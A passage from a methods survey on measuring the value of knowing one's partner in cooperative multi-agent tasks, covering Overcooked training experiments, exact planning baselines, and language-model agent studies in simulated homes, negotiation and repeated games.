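An agent can also do badly with a new partner because that partner leads it into unfamiliar situations. Gessler and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. Each button has two lamps, an even-numbered one that lights up for a cat and an odd-numbered one that lights up for a dog. Bob sees the lamp and guesses the animal. He can always guess correctly by checking whether the lamp's number is odd or even, so knowing which button Alice prefers doesn't help him. Yet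 agents trained in pairs often failed with other partners, because each Bob had learned about only a few lamps. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner.

They suspected the same problem in the original Overcooked kitchens, so they trained agents with copies of themselves, starting from positions that mixed pairs had reached. In each of ten rounds of training, they collected new positions by having every pair among the ten agents play together and saving every tenth state. The total number of training steps was the same as in standard training. The table gives average scores.

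| Kitchen | Standard: own copy | Standard: strangers | Saved states: own copy | Saved states: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, scores with strangers more than doubled. In Coordination Ring, scores with strangers were still 71 below scores with copies, but this gap understates the improvement because scores with copies also rose. The agents had feed-forward networks, so they could not have improved by remembering how a partner behaved. They had practised in more positions, and Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar positions, rather than coordination, are the main difficulty in these kitchens.

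The test somewhat favoured the method, because the saved states came from games among the same ten agents that later served as strangers. Each agent had already practised in positions that these partners create, so it might do less well with others.

A difference in return between baselines can therefore reflect how varied their positions were in training. The single-partner agent of Mon-Williams and colleagues had met fewer partners than their main agent and probably fewer positions too. A type-informed agent can have the same weakness if it learns a separate routine for each type, because it practises each routine only in the positions that arise with that type. A limited range of training positions may also be why *JaxAHT* found agents trained with many partners that outscored a supposed best response. An experimenter can reduce the problem by starting every agent's episodes from the same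 collection of saved states.

Training from saved states helped less in the new OvercookedV2 kitchens, where some cooks cannot see the recipe. In one ring-shaped kitchen, where wrong deliveries lose points, agents scored −12 with strangers after standard training and −16 after training from saved states, though both groups scored about 165 with their own copies. Agents there signalled the recipe in arbitrary ways, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter, and strangers didn't know what the signals meant. In a simpler kitchen, where one cook has to show the other the recipe by starting to cook it, training from saved states raised the score with strangers from 36 to 112. Unfamiliar positions can therefore account for part of a gap even in a kitchen that requires knowledge of the partner.

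### A full view that brought no measurable gain

Yang and colleagues tested how much a limited view reduced their agents' performance. They repeated the entire training procedure with agents that could see the whole kitchen, then tested these agents with the same 12 partners, which still had the limited view.

| Method | Limited view | Full view | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | 249.0 | 256.2 | +7.2 |
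| GAMMA | 163.3 | 143.3 | −20.0 |
| GOAT | 165.5 | 103.0 | −62.5 |

If the limited-view and full-view scores are independent, PIP's gain of 7.2 has a standard error of about 19 and a 95% interval from −31 to 45. The true effect could therefore be anything from a moderate loss to an improvement of nearly a fifth. The reported errors appear to cover only variation between test episodes, so including variation between training runs would probably widen the interval.

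GAMMA's drop in return could be due to chance, but GOAT's is more than four standard errors. A wider view can't lower the best possible return with the same test partners, so GOAT's drop must come from training.

All three methods first train a group of partners, then train a second network to imitate them, and finally train the ego agent with the imitations. In the full-view version, the original partners could also see the whole kitchen. Yang and colleagues point out that a cook with a limited view may search for its partner or wait when it is unsure, and that the full-view ego agents never practised with such cooks. The test nevertheless paired them with such cooks. The experiment therefore changed both the ego agent's view and its training partners, which leaves two of the four combinations untested.

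| | Training partners with limited view | Training partners with full view |
|---|---|---|
| PIP with limited view | 249.0 | — |
| PIP with full view | — | 256.2 |

The two changes could have partly offset each other. For example, the wider view might have added 30 points and the less suitable training partners removed 23. Filling in the lower left cell would separate the effects, since it would change only what the ego agent sees.

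Yang and colleagues ran the comparison in the most open of their four kitchens, where a limited view hides the least. They suggest this may partly explain the small gain. A full view might help more in their ring-shaped kitchen, where a central obstacle often hides the partner. Even a full-view agent is not type-informed, because it still has to learn which jobs its partner prefers.

### Partners that learn alongside the agent

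The partners can also change during training. Suppose the partner in the matching game is another learner that shares the reward. It can then make up for a blind agent's lack of information by becoming predictable. If both settle on always picking left, they earn 10.00. A sighted agent and its partner can do no better, so the experimenter would find no gap, although the total gap with the original partners is 4.00.

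In the prediction game of Tessera and colleagues, blind agents did almost as well as sighted ones when they trained together but failed to learn with fixed partners. The sighted agents' actions depended little on what they saw or remembered when they trained together, but much more on both when they trained with fixed partners. An experimenter who looked only at the agents that trained together might have concluded that the networks could not learn to use information about a partner.

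Training the partners together with the agent measures how much a whole team would lose if one member could not see the others. This is useful to a designer who trains the entire team, but it doesn't measure how much partner modelling a given partner population requires.

A partner with a fixed policy can still adapt within an episode if that policy responds to the ego agent's actions. *ConventionPlay* (2026) trained an agent to test whether its partner would accept a better convention (a shared way of doing the task) before settling on one. When some conventions were better than others, the agent scored 10–50% higher than rival methods with partners that adapt, and 0–5% lower with partners that stick to one convention. It lost reward with these rigid partners because it couldn't immediately distinguish them from adaptive ones. An agent told at the start that its partner was rigid could skip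 the test, so this loss is part of the inference gap.

The result also depends on how common each kind of partner is. If the rivals score about the same with both kinds, testing the partner raises the average score when more than a third of partners adapt, even with the smallest gain and the largest loss.

### Remedies, from strongest to weakest

**Solve a small version exactly.** Planning algorithms can compute the best return without any training. Suppose the ego agent sees the whole state *x*, and a partner of type θ chooses action *b* with probability π_θ(b | x). The partner can then become part of the environment. If the ego agent takes action *a*, the next state is *y* with probability

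P_θ(y | x, a) = Σ_b π_θ(b | x) P(y | x, a, b)

Value iteration finds the best return from each state by repeatedly applying

v_θ(x) = max_a [r_θ(x, a) + γ Σ_y P_θ(y | x, a) v_θ(y)]

until the values stop changing. Here r_θ is the expected reward and γ is the discount factor. V_type is the average of v_θ at the starting state, weighted by the probability of each type. Suppose a tiny kitchen has two cooks who can stand on six cells, face four ways and carry one of three objects or nothing, and a pot with five possible contents. Leaving out cooking times and objects on counters, it has 30 × 16 × 16 × 5 = 38,400 states, which a computer can handle easily.

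V_full is harder to compute because the agent's probabilities for the types become part of the state. After each step, the agent multiplies the probability of each type by P_θ(y | x, a) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. V_blind also requires hiding the partner's position and actions.

Ribeiro and colleagues used planning for their informed agents in 70 small problems. In an earlier version of their study, the agent with the full view used value iteration, and the agent with the restricted view used Perseus, an approximate planner for problems with hidden states. Their own method solved the problem separately for each combination of task and teammate, then chose actions by weighting each solution by the current probability of its combination. It never planned actions to find out which combination it faced, so its score may fall short of V_full.

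Solving a small version of the task exactly removes all training bias, but the result may not hold in a larger kitchen, where a cook may have more reasons to care about its partner or more ways to avoid it. Training the baselines on the small version is also useful, because the gap between their results and the exact values shows how far training can be trusted there.

**One network can be trained both with and without the partner's type.** The network receives the type in a random half of its training episodes and a constant in the other half, with an extra input that indicates which one it is receiving. The experimenter then compares its returns with and without the type. Both returns come from the same weights, settings and partner population, and what the network learns about cooking in one half can help in the other. Each episode must either provide the type throughout or withhold it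 throughout, because the agent could otherwise remember the type after it is withheld.

The two halves can still differ in difficulty, and the network may improve at one at the expense of the other. Each half also gets only half of the training steps, so the total should double. If separate agents were also trained and outscored the shared network, that would reveal interference. The switching has to happen during training, for the same reason that a blind agent has to train blind. When Yang and colleagues blanked out PIP's entire view at a fifth of the steps in a test, its score fell from 249.0 to 207.1. PIP had never been trained on blank views, so unfamiliarity may explain part of that loss.

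**Tuning budgets should be equal.** Each agent gets the same number of trial settings from the same ranges, and the final runs use new seeds. Implementation details can greatly affect performance. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained 22 variants of one algorithm on a cooperative card game, and 11 of them played too poorly even with their own copies. Agents from the other 11 scored about as well with partners from a different variant (4.85) as with partners from another run of the same variant (4.89). In this game, implementation details affected whether agents learned to play competently, but had little effect on how well the competent ones coordinated with unfamiliar partners.

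Agents with equal budgets may not come equally close to their best returns. The full-history agent has the hardest learning problem and may need more trials or steps than the others. If doubling every agent's budget changes the gap, the original budget was too small. Even if the gap stays the same, all the agents may still be stuck on poor strategies.

**Training every agent with two algorithms** lets the experimenter use the better result for each agent, since the gaps are defined by the best possible policies. This would have helped in the StarCraft battle where MAPPO learned nothing from the time step alone but QMIX learned a good script. Tessera and colleagues similarly counted a behaviour as absent from a scenario only if no combination of algorithm and network they tried produced it.

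Agreement between two algorithms is weak evidence if they are likely to fail in the same way. Tessera and colleagues used IPPO and MAPPO, which are both versions of PPO and differ mainly in the critic's input. QMIX, which learns the values of actions instead of adjusting a policy directly, would be a more independent check.

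## The same comparison with language-model agents

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It can act as an agent if a program describes the situation in the model's input text, called the prompt, and carries out the action the model writes in reply. Retraining the model for every baseline takes a lot of computation, and many models run only on their owners' servers, so experimenters usually change the prompt instead. All the baselines then share the same weights, so they don't differ in network size or training steps. But none of them has been trained on the task with the information it receives, so its score may be far below the best return possible with that information.

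### Building the baselines from prompts

To make a partner-blind agent, the experimenter leaves the partner's position, actions and messages out of the prompt. A type-informed agent gets an extra sentence stating the partner's true goal or profile. For a memory-limited agent, the program keeps only the last *k* rounds of the record, or clears the whole record at intervals.

The agent's own replies can leak information past such a cap. Many programs add each reply to the next prompt, so a remark that the partner is slow can stay in the prompt after the program has deleted the observations it was based on. The opening instructions can also leak information, for example by describing the partner as an expert.

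A language model's expectations about partners come from its training text rather than from training with the partner population. The experimenter can't remove these expectations, and they may not fit that population. In the matching game where 90% of partners are type L, the best blind agent always picks left and earns 8.20. A model without this information that picks each side equally often earns 5.00. If the same model earns 9.00 when given its partner's type, the total gap appears to be 4.00 instead of 0.80. Describing the partner population in every agent's prompt would correct this overestimate if the model uses the description.

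Extra text can change a model's behaviour whatever its content, so the type-informed agent needs a control with a prompt of the same length. A true but useless statement, such as the colour of the partner's hat, is a safer filler than a shuffled label. A language model that hasn't learned to ignore the shuffled label may act on the false profile and do worse than it would with no profile.

Prompt-based baselines have no training seeds of their own, but their scores vary with the randomness in the model's replies and with the wording of the prompt. Experimenters often set the model's temperature to 0 so that it always chooses the most probable next word, but replies from hosted models can still vary, as Chu, Joseph and colleagues note in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026). Neither a temperature of 0 nor more episodes with the same prompt addresses the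 variation from wording, so experimenters should write several versions of each prompt and treat them much as they would treat training runs in other experiments.

### Two agents in a simulated home

Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, varied what two household agents could know about each other. One agent played a human and the other a robot, and each ran its own copy of the same language model. Their 1,000 tasks, such as moving plates from the dining table to the kitchen, came from PARTNR, a benchmark set in simulated homes. The model chose actions such as picking up a cup, and the simulator carried them out. Both agents knew the rooms and furniture but had to find the objects, and they couldn't send each other messages. Only the human agent could clean, fill or pour things and switch appliances on or off.

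In the baseline condition, each agent learned about objects only from its own field of view. The researchers could add two kinds of information, both available only while the agents were in the same room. The first, partner state, described briefly what the partner was visibly doing, such as walking in the hallway, and the objects the partner could see at that moment. The second, object knowledge, gave the position and condition of every object that either agent had found, but not which agent had found it. In half of the conditions, the model also had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own.

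The study tested all eight combinations with four models, running the 1,000 tasks once for each. The table gives the success rate without prediction, with the average number of simulator steps in brackets.

| Model | Neither | Object knowledge | Partner state | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% (4,214) | 54.3% (4,914) | 58.8% (4,022) | 62.3% (3,781) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% (3,056) | 76.9% (3,041) | 76.2% (3,425) | 77.5% (3,095) |
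| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4% (4,118) | 79.9% (3,081) | 81.2% (3,193) | 81.1% (2,911) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3% (3,857) | 82.2% (2,951) | 83.6% (3,112) | 82.4% (2,794) |

Partner state alone changed the success rate by between −2.1 and +1.3 points. The difference between two runs has a standard error of about 2 points, so none of these changes is distinguishable from chance. But partner state reduced unnecessary rearrangements with every model (from 38.2% to 28.1% of actions with DeepSeek) and shortened Gemini's episodes by more than a fifth. Partner state therefore seems to add almost nothing here if the return counts only finished tasks, but it is valuable to some of the models if the return also penalises wasted time.

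Object knowledge shortened episodes by about a quarter with Gemini and DeepSeek. But it lowered the smallest model's success rate by 6.6 points, about three standard errors. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that this model could not connect the objects that suddenly appeared in its record with its partner's activity. Its success rate recovered when it also received partner state.

These differences are not the gaps defined earlier. The baseline agents were not partner-blind, because they could see when an agent was holding an object and notice that things had moved. Even in the baseline condition, the robot mentioned its partner in its written reasoning in 10 to 39% of planning steps, depending on the model. Each condition also changed what both agents knew, so the results describe the team rather than one agent with a fixed partner.

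### Predicting the partner

Requiring the models to predict the partner's next action lowered the success rate by 2.1 to 7.1 points in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and information. The instruction gave the models no new observations of the partner, although the prompt now listed the partner's possible actions. The models mentioned their partners far more often, in 55 to 100% of planning steps. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that success fell because agents relied on wrong predictions and left jobs for a partner that never did them. The limit of 250 tokens (words or parts of words) per reply may also have contributed, if the prediction took up space the model needed for reasoning.

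The loss from prediction depended on what else the agents knew. With DeepSeek, it was 7.1 points when they had neither kind of extra information and 2.4 points when they had both.

The researchers scored the predictions in two ways. The lenient score accepted either the partner's current action or its next one, so an agent that saw its partner walking could be marked correct without anticipating anything. The strict score accepted only the next action. Strict scoring reduced accuracy on the type of action, such as walking or picking something up, by more than a third on average. It also roughly halved the benefit of partner state, from about 14 points to about 7 with the larger Llama model.

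### Complete knowledge of the world

Szlatincsán and colleagues then gave the two Llama models the true position and condition of every object at all times. In the condition without partner state or prediction, this shortened episodes by 43%. Yet the larger model completed 76.9% of tasks, no more than the 77.5% it had reached with a limited view and both partner state and prediction. The unnecessary work fell only to 86% of its earlier level with the larger model and 94% with the smaller.

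Even with a full view of the world, the agents predicted the wrong type of next action for their partner more than half the time. The best strict accuracy was 43.8% for the robot, choosing among the human's 14 types of action, and 45.9% for the human, choosing among the robot's 9. Both were better than random guessing, which would be right about 7% and 11% of the time. Requiring the agents to make these predictions still lowered the success rate in all four conditions with a full view.

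Full observability therefore doesn't give an upper bound on the value of partner knowledge. A complete list of objects doesn't include the partner's policy or plan, and an agent that knew these might do better. Even without knowing these, an agent that sees every object might score higher than the models did, because the models may have used that information badly.

This experiment allows a stronger reference because both agents run the same model. An agent could receive a copy of its partner's prompt, run the model on it, and see roughly what the partner would do. Events before the partner's next decision would still cause some errors, but the agent would know much more about its partner's plans than it could learn from a list of objects.

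### Inferring or receiving the type in a negotiation

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared inferred and supplied types more directly. A language model negotiates a price with a simulated buyer or seller, whose type consists of its limit price, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). A fixed program sets the simulated counterpart's offers, and a second language model only puts them into words.

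The tested model either had to infer its partner's type, received a summary of the exact type probabilities after each round, or was told the true type. The comparison also included a reference policy computed by planning. An agent that knew the program and the partner population could calculate the probabilities from the history, so supplying them doesn't raise the best possible return, and any gain from them reflects a weakness of the model. The further gain from being told the true type is closer to an inference gap.

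The table divides the difference in return between each model and the reference policy into three parts, which add up to 100%.

| Model | Gain from exact probabilities | Further gain from the true type | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

Information about the counterpart's type barely helped GPT-4o-mini, but with Claude Opus 4.7 it closed the whole difference and more. Testing only GPT-4o-mini would therefore have wrongly suggested that the type hardly matters. GPT-4o-mini was simply a poor negotiator. When a deal was possible, it won an average of 19% of the available surplus (the range between the two sides' limit prices), while three simple rules that conceded a fixed percentage with each offer won 27 to 39%. Zhang and colleagues warn that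 a small gain from the exact probabilities doesn't show that a model had already inferred the type well.

The −31% means that Claude Opus 4.7 beat the reference policy when it was given the type. This is possible because the reference policy acts on the probabilities alone, so its return estimates V_full, not V_type. The last column therefore combines the return lost through poor bargaining with the return gained from having the type.

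In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues removed the counterpart's messages and left only its prices and decisions. All three models won a larger share of the surplus. Claude Opus 4.6's share rose from 0.670 to 0.706, Grok 4.20's from 0.588 to 0.630 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.188 to 0.216, although only Grok's increase had a 95% interval that excluded zero. Extra messages can't lower the best possible return, so the models probably responded to friendly or pressing language as they had learned to from their training text, even when this lost them money.

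### Meeting the same partner again

A prompt can contain a perfect record of every earlier round, but a longer record doesn't always raise the return. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had copies of the same model play one another for up to 500 rounds, with the last 0 to 80 rounds in the prompt. It tested seven models in four games where selfish play hurts the group, with three runs per setting. Longer records reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In a game of trust, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51.2% of the time with two rounds in the prompt and 9.5% with 80, and its reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19.

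The partner's memory grew too, so these results don't show how much an agent gains from a longer memory when its partner is fixed. To test whether prompt length caused the drop in cooperation, Liu and colleagues replaced the record with an equally long one that showed invented cooperation. Much of the cooperation returned, so the record's content mattered, not just its length.

*Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using scripted partners. The model Qwen3-8B played 50 rounds of a stag hunt, a game in which players get the highest payoff only if both make the risky choice. Each partner had fixed probabilities of cooperating and of carrying out its choice successfully. With the history in its prompt, the model fell 65% short of the best possible payoff. When it also had to rate its partner's traits after each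 round, the shortfall was 15%. Both versions had the same information, so most of the original shortfall came from failing to use it. A comparison with a type-informed agent would therefore have greatly overstated the inference gap.

Writing about the partner helped in this game but hurt in the simulated homes. This may be because the game's partners had stable traits that mattered in every round, while the household agents had to guess a single next step.

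Chu and colleagues tested stored memory in groups of six agents that answered questions together. Two agents in each group always held the useful passages, but nobody told the others which two. A separate program chose whom each agent consulted, and it learned from the scores of the revised answers. After 40 questions, the same agents answered 40 more, with the program's memory kept, emptied or shuffled among the peers. The researchers repeated this 12 times with each of two models.

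Keeping a memory, compared with having an empty one, raised the share of consultations that went to another agent with a useful passage by 4.9 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 4.1 for Gemma-4-31B. Answer quality, on a 100-point scale, changed by −1.3 points (95% interval −3.2 to 0.6) for Qwen and 0.2 points (−0.6 to 1.0) for Gemma, so better knowledge of whom to ask had no detectable effect on the answers. This may be partly because the Qwen agents adopted a peer's answer in only about a quarter of the cases where the two disagreed.

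The study's closest equivalent to a partner-blind agent chose peers at random. With Qwen, it scored 31.6, compared with 34.9 for a program that started with an empty memory and 33.6 for one that kept its memory. Learning about the peers during the 40 questions therefore seems to have helped, while remembering them from before did not. The study had no type-informed condition, in which the program would know from the start who held the useful passages, so it's unclear how much further better knowledge of the peers could have raised the score.

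### From a gap between prompts to a claim about the task

The gap between the scores from two prompts shows directly whether telling this model about its partner improves its results. As evidence about the task, each score is only a lower limit on the best return possible with the information in that prompt. Apart from sampling error, a high score with the type in the prompt shows that V_type is at least that high, but a low score without the type doesn't show that V_blind is low. The gap between the scores can therefore be larger or smaller than the gap between V_type and V_blind, as the matching game with 90% type L partners showed.

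Scores come closer to the true limits if experimenters test several models and prompt wordings and keep the best for each kind of information. They should choose the best on one set of episodes and measure it on another, because the top score among many candidates is partly luck. With scripted partners, a planner can sometimes compute the blind agent's best return exactly, and a high type-informed score then gives a lower limit on the total gap.

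If the gap is near zero, the experimenter should also check whether the model could have acted on the information. *The Collaboration Gap* used a similar check for mazes. It gave a single model both halves of a divided map before asking two copies to solve the maze with half each. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse in pairs, but the solo test showed that many of them could handle the maze and the divided map. For partner information, the experimenter can describe a partner's type and a single situation, then ask the model for the best action. If the model chooses the same action for every type when the best actions differ, its near-zero gap can't show how much knowing the partner helps in the task.
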